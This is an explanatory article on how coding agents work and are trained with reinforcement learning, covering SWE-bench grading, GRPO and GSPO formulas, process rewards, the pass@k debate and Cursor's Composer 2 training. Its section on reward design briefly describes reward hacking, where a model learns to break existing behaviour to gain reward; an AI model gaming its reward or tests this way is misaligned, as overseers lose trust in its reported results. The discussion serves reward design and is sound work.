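# Coding Agents Trained with Reinforcement Learning and the Evidence on Developer Productivity

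## What is a coding agent, and how does it differ from earlier coding assistants?

A coding agent is a language model that carries out a software task over many steps by reading files, editing them and running commands. A language model by itself only produces text. It has learned to continue any text it is given by training on an enormous body of writing, including code. The first coding assistants used this ability to suggest a few lines of code or answer a question, and the developer did the rest. An agent also runs the code and uses the result to choose its next step. Many current agents have also been trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the score for each attempt changes how it behaves later.

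Writing code is only one part of software development, so how much a coding tool can speed up the work depends on which parts it takes over.

### One bug, from report to release

SymPy is a free library for doing algebra in the programming language Python. Its kernS function turns text such as "(2*x)/(x-1)" into an expression that a program can calculate with. A user reported that this input made the function crash, because the code tried to use a value named "kern" before setting it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announces a set of test problems for coding agents, uses the report as an example of a clearly described problem.

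A project like SymPy keeps its files and the history of every change to them in a repository, often on the website GitHub. The bug report goes onto the project's list of issues. A developer takes it up, makes a branch (a separate copy of the work that leaves the main version unchanged) and looks for the faulty lines. After editing them, she runs the project's tests, which are small programs that call parts of the software and compare the results with the right answers. She would normally also add a test for this bug, to catch it if someone reintroduces it.

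Then she records the edits as a commit, which anyone can later undo, and opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main codebase. According to GitHub's documentation, colleagues then comment on particular lines, automated checks run, and the developer adds further commits in reply. Some projects require an approving review before anyone can merge the change. After the merge, most users still have the old kernS until the maintainers publish a release, a packaged version with a number and a list of changes.

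*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) treats this sequence as a production line from lines of code to releases. Each generation of tools has reached further along it.

### Four kinds of help with the same bug

GitHub Copilot was the first widely adopted assistant built on a language model. GitHub opened it to all individual developers on 21 June 2022, at $10 a month (GitHub, 2022). It was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines of code as the developer typed. For the kernS bug, the developer has to read the report, find the function and put the cursor in the right place before Copilot can help. It might then finish the line that gives "kern" a value, or draft the new test from a one-line description. It doesn't run code, so she has to test the suggestion herself to find out whether it works.

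Chat came next, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The developer could now paste in the function and the error message, ask what was wrong, and get back an explanation with a corrected version. She still had to copy text between the chat and her editor. According to Demirer and colleagues, this became easier in September 2023, when Copilot and the code editor Cursor added chat to the editor with direct access to the codebase.

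Interactive agents, which some papers call "sync agents", arrived in early 2025. They work while the developer watches and steers. Nikolic (2025), in *Introducing GitHub Copilot agent mode (preview)*, describes an early one. If asked to fix the crash, the agent finds the relevant file, proposes an edit and a command that runs the tests, reads the output and tries again if something fails. The developer had to approve each terminal command and could undo the last edit. Nikolic reported that the agent did well in small repositories, but that reorganising code across many files of a large one was hard for any agent at the time. Because the agent was slower, he also advised developers to use a simpler editing mode for small, well-defined tasks, which probably include the kernS bug.

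A developer gives an autonomous agent (called an "async agent" in some papers) a task and comes back for the result. OpenAI launched Codex, an agent of this kind, on 16 May 2025, and GitHub (2025) followed three days later with an agent that can be assigned issues. A developer assigns the kernS report to Copilot as she would to a colleague. The agent starts a temporary computer in a data centre, copies the repository onto it, makes and tests the change, puts its commits into a draft pull request, and then notifies her. In *Introducing Codex* (2025), OpenAI said that tasks usually took 1 to 30 minutes and acknowledged that users could not yet correct the agent while it worked.

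People still handled the later steps, partly by design. GitHub's agent can push changes only to branches it has created, and by default the developer who asks it for a pull request cannot approve that request. OpenAI told users to review all of its agent's code before using it.

| Step for the kernS bug | Autocomplete | Chat | Interactive agent | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the problem | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
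| Find the faulty code | Developer | Developer, with explanations from the model | Agent | Agent |
| Write the fix | Developer, with suggestions | Model drafts, developer inserts | Agent, under supervision | Agent |
| Run the tests | Developer | Developer | Agent, under supervision | Agent |
| Commit and open a pull request | Developer | Developer | Developer, sometimes with the agent's help | Agent |
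| Review and merge | People | People | People | People |
| Publish a release | People | People | People | People |

The two right-hand columns overlap, since Codex and Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, can both work in either way. Demirer and colleagues note that the two ways of working differ in practice by the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises it.

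### Inside the loop

Both kinds of agent run on the same simple cycle. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains it for Codex, and other agents differ mostly in detail. Applied to kernS, a session might go like this:

1. The harness, which is the program around the model, assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a description of each available tool, a note of which folder the work is in, and the developer's request.
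2. The model responds with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a command to run. Here the command would be the failing example from the bug report. The model cannot run it, so the harness does.
3. The harness adds the output (the crash message) to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model.
4. The model asks for the contents of the file that contains kernS, then for an edit to it, then for a run of the tests. After each call the harness returns the result in the same way.
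5. The model responds with an ordinary message, such as a note that it has fixed the crash, and no tool call. The loop ends there.

The loop ends when the model stops calling tools, even if the bug remains. Nothing in the basic loop forces the model to run the tests. Developers can also end the loop by limiting the number of passes. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes a similar repair that takes four passes, where a limit of two would have stopped the agent before it edited anything.

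Besides passing messages along, the harness keeps the conversation within the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, so the prompt keeps growing, and a single request from a user can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the older material with a summary. Instructions from early in a session can get lost that way, so Anthropic advises developers to keep lasting rules in a separate file that the harness reloads each time. The harness also enforces permissions. If the developer has forbidden a command, the model receives a refusal instead of the result and usually tries something else. The wording of the tool descriptions matters too, and Nikolic reports that his team spent much of its development time on them and on the standing instructions.

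### How tests grade a change

Comparing or training coding agents requires judging thousands of fixes without a person reading each one. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual method in *SWE-bench*, a benchmark built from the ordinary development workflow. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that were merged, were linked to an issue, and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the human fix and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

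In each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix, but it doesn't see the tests. The codebases average 438,000 lines, while the human fix changes about 33 lines on average, so much of the difficulty is finding the right place to edit.

SWE-bench grades each change with two groups of tests. A fail-to-pass test fails before the requested change and should pass after it. One fail-to-pass test for kernS inputs "(2*x)/(x-1)" and checks that the function returns the right expression. A pass-to-pass test covers behaviour that already worked and must still work afterwards. If an agent fixed this one input with a shortcut that garbled others, the fail-to-pass test would pass, but a pass-to-pass test should catch the damage. The median SWE-bench task has 51 pass-to-pass tests. A change counts as a success only if every test in both groups passes, and it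 need not resemble the human fix.

That last provision works only if the tests are sound, and many of them were too narrow. OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 of the tasks. In 61.1% of them, at least one reviewer judged that the tests might reject a valid solution. One issue, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had chosen later, in a discussion the agent couldn't access. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators responded with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that passed the review.

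A score on these tasks depends on the harness as well as the model. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 resolved 2.7% of a smaller set of SWE-bench tasks in an early harness and 28.3% in a better one.

### Learning from examples and learning from a score

The older way to teach a model to fix bugs is to train it to imitate human fixes. Jimenez and colleagues did this with two models they called SWE-Llama, using 19,000 pairs of an issue and the human-written change that resolved it. This training rewards closeness to the example, so a near copy with one fatal mistake scores better than a different fix that works.

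Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts, without giving it a correct answer to imitate. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this process for the company's own coding model. The environment is an isolated copy of a codebase where the agent can act and its work can be tested. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first tool call to the last. The reward is the rollout's score. In the simplest case, it is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails, though Cursor also scores qualities such as brevity.

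The policy is the model, viewed as a way of choosing the next action. It gives the probability π(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁) of taking action aᵢ, given the task x and all the earlier actions a and their results y. For kernS, it might give a 60% chance to opening the faulty file and a 10% chance to running the entire test suite. Training runs many rollouts and adjusts the model to make the actions in high-scoring rollouts more likely.

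Developers of agents tend to use imitation first and then reinforcement learning. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate 5,000 successful attempts by a larger one. It then resolved 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. After reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks, with eight attempts at each, it resolved 8.6%. A somewhat larger model went from 7.8% to 12.4%. Both models improved without new examples to copy. But the experiment was designed to test cheaper environments and did not compare reinforcement learning with an equal amount of further imitation, so it doesn't show which method improves a model more.

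### Agents in late 2026

In the first SWE-bench tests, in 2023, the best model resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Cursor's report lists a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified for GPT-5, a 2025 model. The Verified set has since lost much of its value as a measure, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on it after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the human fixes from memory. Researchers have moved to broader tests. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey from November, covers successors that use other programming languages, include screenshots in the problem, or require building whole new features. Cursor's own benchmark draws on its engineers' daily work. Its median task changes 181 lines, and the task descriptions are much shorter than those in public benchmarks.

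Daily use has also changed. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can chain dozens of actions, correct its course and start other agents for parts of a job. In early 2025, Copilot users approved each terminal command. Interactive Claude Code sessions now start by default in a mode where an automatic filter reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the developer.

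## How does reinforcement learning improve a coding agent?

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring rollouts more likely through many small changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

The hard part of setting up reinforcement learning for coding agents was grading their work. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trace the recent history in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. SWE-Gym, from late 2024, turned real repositories into environments where a program could test an agent's changes. SWE-RL, from early 2025, used a simpler grade based on how similar the model's change was to the human one. Later that year, DeepSWE-Preview was trained by reinforcement learning alone in environments that run the code. Training on automatically checked results is now a standard stage in building coding agents.

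### One training step

Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model whose weights its developer, Moonshot AI, has published. Each step of their run went like this:

1. The training program picks 16 tasks. Each has a written request and a repository or other working environment.
2. The model attempts every task eight times, each time in a fresh, isolated environment. The attempts differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. This gives 128 rollouts.
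3. When a rollout ends, the program runs the task's checks on whatever the agent left behind and converts the results into a reward.
4. The program compares each reward with the rewards of the other attempts at the same task. The result is the rollout's advantage.
5. The program updates the weights twice, using 64 rollouts each time. Text that the model wrote in rollouts with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and text from rollouts with a negative advantage becomes less likely. The output of tools doesn't count, since the model didn't write it.

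The run took 108 such steps, or about 13,800 rollouts, on 64 high-end graphics processors. Each task appeared in only one step. The researchers kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of extra ones, called a LoRA adapter, which requires much less computing power for a trillion-parameter model.

### From test results to advantages

The reward in this study gives partial credit for the requested change, but only if the agent has broken nothing:

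R = 1[all pass-to-pass tests pass] × (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N) / N

N is the number of requested checks. Fⱼ is the result of check j, normally 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a single broken pass-to-pass test reduces the whole reward to 0.

Suppose a task has 12 requested checks and the model makes four attempts. They pass 3, 6, 12 and 12 checks, but the third attempt also breaks an old test. The program then standardises the rewards within the group:

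Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Here Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread from their mean. In this group the mean is 0.44 and the standard deviation is 0.37.

| Rollout | Requested checks passed | Old tests | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 12 | All pass | 0.25 | −0.51 |
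| 2 | 6 of 12 | All pass | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 12 of 12 | One fails | 0 | −1.18 |
| 4 | 12 of 12 | All pass | 1 | 1.52 |

Rollout 3 contains a complete feature but ranks last by design. If the reward only deducted something for each broken test, the model could learn to break existing behaviour in order to add new behaviour, which would be a form of reward hacking. Rollout 2 did only half the job, but it is slightly reinforced because it scored above the group's average.

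With an all-or-nothing reward, the same four attempts would have scored 0, 0, 0 and 1. The first three would each have an advantage of −0.58 and the last would have 1.73, so an attempt that completed half of the feature would get the same advantage as one that completed a quarter.

Comparing attempts with each other also saves a lot of computation. PPO, an older algorithm, needs a separate value model to estimate how well an attempt should score, and that model is usually about as large as the one being trained. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), published in 2024, replaces the value model with the average score of a group of attempts at the same task.

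### The clipped update

The advantages say which rollouts to encourage, and a further formula controls how far each update may go. Mehta and colleagues used GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation), which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, developed at Alibaba for its Qwen models. Training adjusts the weights to increase this quantity:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ min( sᵢ(θ) Âᵢ , clip(sᵢ(θ), 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) Âᵢ ) ]

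sᵢ(θ) = ( π_θ(yᵢ | x) / π_old(yᵢ | x) )^(1/|yᵢ|)

The symbols are:

- θ stands for the model's weights, and E for the average over tasks and their groups of rollouts. Σᵢ adds up the G rollouts in a group.
- x is the task and yᵢ is the text that the model wrote in rollout i. |yᵢ| is its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- π_θ(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the current model would write exactly that text. It is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens. π_old is the same probability under the model that produced the rollouts.
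- sᵢ(θ) is the ratio of the two, averaged over the tokens (as a geometric mean). It starts at 1 and rises as the rollout becomes more likely.
- Âᵢ is the advantage from the previous formula.
- clip returns sᵢ unchanged if it lies between 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high, and otherwise returns the nearer limit. min takes the smaller of the two products.

The ratio is needed because rollouts take a lot of compute, so each batch is used for more than one update. After the first update the model has changed, so it is learning from attempts it might no longer make. Clipping limits how much it can learn from them. Once a good rollout's ratio passes the upper limit, making the rollout more likely no longer increases J, and it stops contributing to the update. The same happens when a bad rollout's ratio falls below the lower limit. If an update has made a bad rollout *more* likely, however, the min keeps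 the unclipped value, so later updates can still correct the mistake.

Zheng and colleagues set the limits at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. These limits are small, but the ratio is a per-token average, so a value of 1.0004 for a 1,000-token rollout means that the whole rollout has become about one and a half times as likely.

GRPO computes a separate ratio for each token. Zheng and colleagues argue that these ratios don't match the reward, which belongs to the whole rollout, and that they mostly add noise, which builds up over long texts. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models like Kimi, which send each token through only a few of their many parts, or "experts". In one such Qwen model, roughly 10% of the experts handling the same text changed after every update. Training this model with GSPO was more stable than with GRPO and led to better scores with the same amount of compute.

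*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares runs of a GSPO-style method with and without the importance ratio as a weight, keeping the clipping in both. The learning curves mostly overlapped, so the method's benefit may come from discarding whole rollouts whose ratio is too far from 1, rather than from the weighting.

### The two divisions that Dr. GRPO drops

GRPO divides by the length of the rollout and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that both divisions distort what the model learns. They proposed a version without them, called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right").

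Some training methods divide each attempt's advantage by its length in tokens. If two failed attempts have the same negative advantage but one is four times as long, each token in the longer one gets a quarter of the penalty. The model therefore drifts towards long, rambling answers when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the growth in response length to this division, though researchers had often read that growth as a sign of deeper reasoning.

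Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes how much each task counts. When nearly all attempts at a task fail, or nearly all succeed, the rewards have little spread, and dividing by a small number inflates the advantages. With eight attempts and a pass/fail reward, a task solved once has 44% of the total weight of a task solved four times without the division, and 66% with it.

Cursor dropped both divisions when training Composer 2. It removed the first to avoid the length bias, and the second because standardising greatly magnifies small differences in behaviour when every attempt in a group is equally correct. For example, if eight attempts all work, but four get a reward of 1.00 and four get 0.99 because of some detail of style, standardising gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for four passes and four failures.

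Dividing by the standard deviation can help with hard tasks, though. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) includes a simulation with 6,000 tasks of realistic difficulty, in which GRPO improved faster than Dr. GRPO on the tasks that started out hardest. The simulation represented the model as a single number per task, so it leaves out everything that a real model carries over from one task to another. Mehta and colleagues kept the standard deviation, and the exponent 1/|yᵢ| in GSPO also spreads a rollout's effect on the update over its length, as GRPO does. Their trained model nevertheless finished its work in fewer steps than the original.

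### When every attempt fails

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. With a pass/fail reward this happens whenever all attempts fail or all succeed. For a task that the model solves with probability q, the chance is

q^G + (1 − q)^G

If an agent succeeds on a task 10% of the time, the chance that eight rollouts all succeed or all fail is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or 43%. At a success rate of 5%, it is 66%. The tasks with the most left to learn are therefore the most likely to produce groups with no training signal, and each of these groups still takes the compute of eight full rollouts.

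Partial credit avoids this problem as long as some attempts get further than others, but learning can still stall. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes training on programming problems so hard that no attempt passed every test. Rewarding only full passes didn't work. Rewarding each passed test got learning started, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of attempts passing every test. Training succeeded when it started with partial credit and then switched to rewarding only full passes. Kimi started much closer to success because its failed attempts usually had most of the feature in place. This may be why Mehta and colleagues could use partial credit throughout.

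A model can also learn from ranking its own failed attempts. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model compare pairs of its failed attempts and judge which had made more useful progress. The ranking raised or lowered the rewards for failed attempts by at most 0.15, so no failure could score higher than a success. A model with 14 billion parameters resolved 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified after this training, compared with 32.1% after training on test results alone. Random adjustments of the same size did not produce the gain. However, the model could see the human fix when judging, so some of the extra information came from outside the model.

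### What 1,700 tasks changed in one model

Mehta and colleagues tested whether an agent trained this way learns habits specific to one benchmark or something more general. They used 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000, the agent had to change a real repository, and in the other 700 it had to produce a result in a command-line environment. The requests stated requirements that the checks could grade separately, including what the agent had to leave unchanged. The agent never saw the checks for the requested behaviour.

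They then tested the model before and after training on six benchmarks, none of which shared a task with the training set. In DeepSWE, which is unrelated to the agent DeepSWE-Preview, the model must add new features to existing projects. The Terminal-Bench versions contain difficult command-line tasks. In SWE-Marathon, the model must build complete systems and has up to ten hours for each.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before (%) | After (%) | 95% interval for the gain (points) |
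|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

All six benchmark scores rose. Two of the benchmarks used a harness that the model was not trained on, and four were released after the researchers had collected the training tasks. On DeepSWE, the median number of steps per task fell from 150 to 98.

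To see what had changed, the researchers read pairs of rollouts on tasks that only the trained model solved. Most of the original model's failures on DeepSWE were close, and the median failed attempt passed 86% of the target tests. In one task with 20 requirements, the original model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The researchers call this failure "lost requirements". The trained model followed the specification and passed all 137 tests.

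They found three more problems with the original model's work. It often tested only the cases that its code already handled. When asked to support default values in both named and unnamed functions, it wrote a solution for unnamed ones and tested only those, whereas the trained model began with the named example in the request. The original model also broke things it should have preserved, in one case deleting two components of a website to stop the page layout from shifting. Sometimes it checked its work against its own mistaken assumption. It treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional and built its reference data the same way, so its test could not reveal the error. The trained model checked its work against a two-dimensional case it had built with a known exact answer.

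The evidence that training helped this model is fairly good overall but weak for any single benchmark. The intervals for three of the six gains include zero. On SWE-Marathon, the gain is four more tasks out of 20. Every new score comes from a single run, and chance matters at this scale. For example, the researchers' own run of the original model on DeepSWE scored 26.5%, while the public leaderboard gives 31.0% for the same model and harness. The pooled gain across benchmarks is 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 11, counting Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 once because they share most of their tasks.

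It is harder to say why the training helped. The researchers link each improved habit to a feature of their tasks or reward. For example, they link the agent's protection of existing behaviour to the reward of zero it received for breaking a test. This is plausible, but they did only one training run. To separate the effects of these features, they would have needed comparison runs, such as one with a pass/fail reward or one that trained the model by imitation on the same tasks. They also chose which rollouts to read from among the trained model's successes. All three authors work for Surge AI, which sells this kind of training data and supplied the tasks.

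### Credit for single steps

In all the methods above, every action in a rollout shares one advantage. An agent may find the right file on its fifth turn and ruin the fix on its fortieth, and the update then makes both actions less likely. Working out which actions led to the reward is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as rollouts get longer.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward based only on the final test result ignores how the agent worked. An agent that repeats commands and tries to open files that don't exist still earns full reward if it recovers in time, while one that carefully reproduces the bug but makes one mistake at the end gets nothing. A process reward is meant to fix this by scoring the steps along the way, and researchers published several versions for coding agents in 2026.

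*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much individual decisions mattered by replaying a rollout with different ones. It picks up to four decisions at which the model was uncertain, restores the environment to each of those moments, and makes the model choose a different action and finish the rollout. The advantage of the original decision is the original result minus the new one. A decision gets +1 if the original attempt passed and the replay failed, and 0 if both passed, because it made no difference. A full run used 321 processor-hours, compared with 188 for ordinary GRPO, but giving GRPO the extra time barely helped. With equal time on the same hardware, the replay method reached 41.7% on SWE-bench Verified and GRPO reached 36.7%.

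Another approach is to have a second model grade the agent's steps against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Huang and colleagues' rubric covered whether the agent follows a sensible workflow, gains information, plans from what it has learned and avoids errors. They used the grades to select examples for imitation. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes rubric grades in the reward. When another group reran this method on its own model, the model scored 60.5% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% with GRPO.

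In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) preferred milestones that a program can check without a model's opinion. Their method tracks how many of the relevant files the agent has read, and it reruns the tests in a copy of the environment after every change. The reward for each action is the change it makes to a progress score. For the tests, the score is the fraction of fail-to-pass tests fixed, minus 0.1 if any old test is broken, minus half the fraction of old tests broken. For example, an edit that fixes three of four fail-to-pass tests but breaks two of 50 old ones raises the score from 0 to 0.63. If the next edit repairs the two broken tests, the score rises to 0.75 and the reward for that edit is 0.12. The agent gains nothing by breaking tests in order to repair them, because the loss and the gain cancel out.

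Training with milestones raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 53.6% to 63.8%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the model scored 39.3% with milestones and 33.9% with GRPO. Most of the benefit came from the tests rather than from the record of files read. The extra test runs happen while the model works on its next turn and add only about two seconds per rollout. But the method needs a list of the relevant files, which often comes from the human-written fix.

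### New ability or better odds?

A model that solves a task one time in 20 before training and 12 times in 20 afterwards is much more useful, but it may not have learned anything new, since it could already produce the solution. Researchers study this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Before training, the model in this example has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of 96%. If training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, the trained model should have a higher pass@1 than the original but lose its lead as k grows.

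In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the original models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the programming results, because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, did let it solve problems that the original could not.

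Later work on a small mathematics model supports the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given up to 64 attempts, the untrained model solved all of them, though longer training did add a modest gain in reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the likely mechanism, which is again the silent group. If the model never solves a problem in training, there is no successful attempt to reinforce, so ordinary training stalls on the problems from which the model would have to gain new ability.

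In most of these experiments, the model gives a single answer without using tools. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that agents acting over many turns might escape the limit. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this on question answering rather than programming, using an agent that runs a series of searches, each depending on what the last one found. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the trained agent solved 81 and the original 77. The trained agent solved five that the original never did and missed one that the original solved, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The advantage over imitation is firmer. A copy of the model trained to imitate worked solutions to the same 200 training problems solved only 73 questions. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine that this copy missed,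 and missed one that the copy solved.

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities comes from code. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) reports on a model trained to write programs that solve an optimisation problem. The best of nearly 192,000 different programs from the untrained model produced solutions 24% worse than the reference solutions, while the trained model's programs produced solutions 5% worse. At that scale, sampling more programs is not a practical substitute for training. The gain was narrow, because the trained model did no better than before on a general programming test.

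Cursor reports that both average performance and best-of-K, the best result among K attempts, rose throughout Composer 2's training. It concludes that training expanded the range of problems the model could solve and also made it more likely to solve those already within its range. Whether the results support the claim of a wider range depends on how large K is. If training raises a task's success rate from 1% to 10%, the chance of solving it within eight attempts rises from 8% to 57%, even though the model could already solve it before training. Yue and colleagues found that the original models overtook the trained ones only at much larger numbers of attempts.

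Part of the disagreement is about what "could already find" means. Random typing would produce any program with enough attempts, so the claim is meaningful only for a practical number of attempts. For someone who delegates a task and gets one result back, a better chance of success may be nearly all that matters. Model developers have more reason to care whether training adds new solutions or only makes existing ones more likely, because they have to decide whether to spend on more reinforcement learning or on a stronger starting model. Mehta and colleagues' results don't settle this question for coding agents. Their original model solved none of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4 and the trained one solved five, but each model had only one attempt per task. The original might have solved the same five if given 64 attempts at each.

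## How are commercial coding agents trained?

Most companies that sell coding agents disclose little about how they train them. Cursor published an unusually full account of Composer 2, the coding model it released in March 2026 for its own editor. The company took an existing model, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks like the ones its customers set.

### The starting model

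Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Cursor chose it after comparing three open models on coding knowledge, keeping track of a file through many edits, and predicting the text of Cursor's private codebase. Kimi had the best score for knowledge, while DeepSeek V3.2 did better on the other two tests. Kimi also ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor ignored scores on coding-agent benchmarks because reinforcement learning can change those abilities drastically.

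The first phase was continued pretraining, in which the model kept learning to predict the next token, but now mostly on code. Most of this phase used sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter stage extended them to 256,000 to prepare the model for long sessions, and a brief round of imitation training on coding tasks followed.

Cursor tested whether the extra pretraining was worthwhile by giving a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it and then putting each version through the same reinforcement learning run. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned more reward afterwards.

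### Practising in the customers' harness

During reinforcement learning, the model never trained on the same task twice. In the later stages, Cursor favoured harder tasks, which it identified partly by how many turns earlier attempts had needed.

The attempts ran in the same harness that customers use, with the same tools for editing files, running commands and searching the codebase. Cursor kept a second copy of its production servers running to supply those tools. It deliberately departed from the production setup in a few ways, such as checking tool calls more strictly to teach the model precision.

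There is some evidence that it helps to train a model in the harness it will be used in. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model separately in three harnesses. Before training, the model solved 57.2% to 64.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, depending on the harness. Training added 5.8 to 9.4 points. The paper also tested KAT-Coder, another team's coding model. KAT-Coder scored 3.4 points above its own starting model in Claude Code, but 0.4 points below it in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Du and colleagues could not isolate the cause. A company that controls both the model and the harness can avoid this problem.

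### Uneven rollouts and stale weights

Some rollouts finish in minutes, while others run for most of an hour. If the training program waits for every rollout in a batch, much of the hardware sits idle. In one job that worked this way, Du and colleagues found 31 stalls between batches, with a median length of 39 minutes.

Cursor's training is asynchronous, so new rollouts keep starting while other machines update the weights. Du and colleagues compared training with and without asynchronous rollouts. After adjusting for a difference in hardware, they estimated that a training step took 1.0 hour with them and 1.9 hours without.

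The drawback is that a rollout that began before an update comes partly or wholly from an older version of the model. Cursor limits this by sending new weights to the machines that generate rollouts after every training step. The machines can load them mid-rollout, so the later part of a long rollout comes from a newer model than the beginning. Sending a trillion parameters each time would be slow, but each update changes the weights so little that the differences compress to a few gigabytes.

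In mixture-of-experts models, tiny numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can send the same token to different experts. The training software then calculates the wrong probability for what the model wrote. Cursor records which experts handled each token and reuses most of those choices in training. When Du and colleagues replayed the choice of experts in their own system, the correlation between the log-probabilities from generation and training rose from 0.9946 to 0.9993.

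### Summaries that share the reward

Composer 2 learns during training to write the summaries that replace older material when the context window fills up. One rollout can consist of several stretches of work, where each new stretch starts from the model's summary of the previous one.

The final reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries. If a summary leaves out the name of the faulty file and the attempt then fails, training makes that kind of summary less likely. Cursor found that training the model to summarise in this way led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than a separate summarising prompt.

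### Rewards for style and a penalty for effort

Correct code can still be unpleasant to work with, so Cursor added rewards for coding style and communication. It also penalised poor use of tools, such as creating a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. It added some of these rewards in response to habits the model developed during training, such as putting long passages of reasoning into code comments.

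A separate penalty discourages wasted effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in a rollout, and the constants k and q set the shape of the curve. The curve rises but is concave, so each extra unit of effort adds less to the penalty than the one before.

Cursor has not published its values for k and q. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the formula becomes 2(√(1 + x) − 1), which gives these penalties:

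| Task | Effort of shorter attempt | Penalty | Effort of longer attempt | Penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 2.0 | 8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Hard | 99 | 18.0 | 104 | 18.5 | 0.5 |

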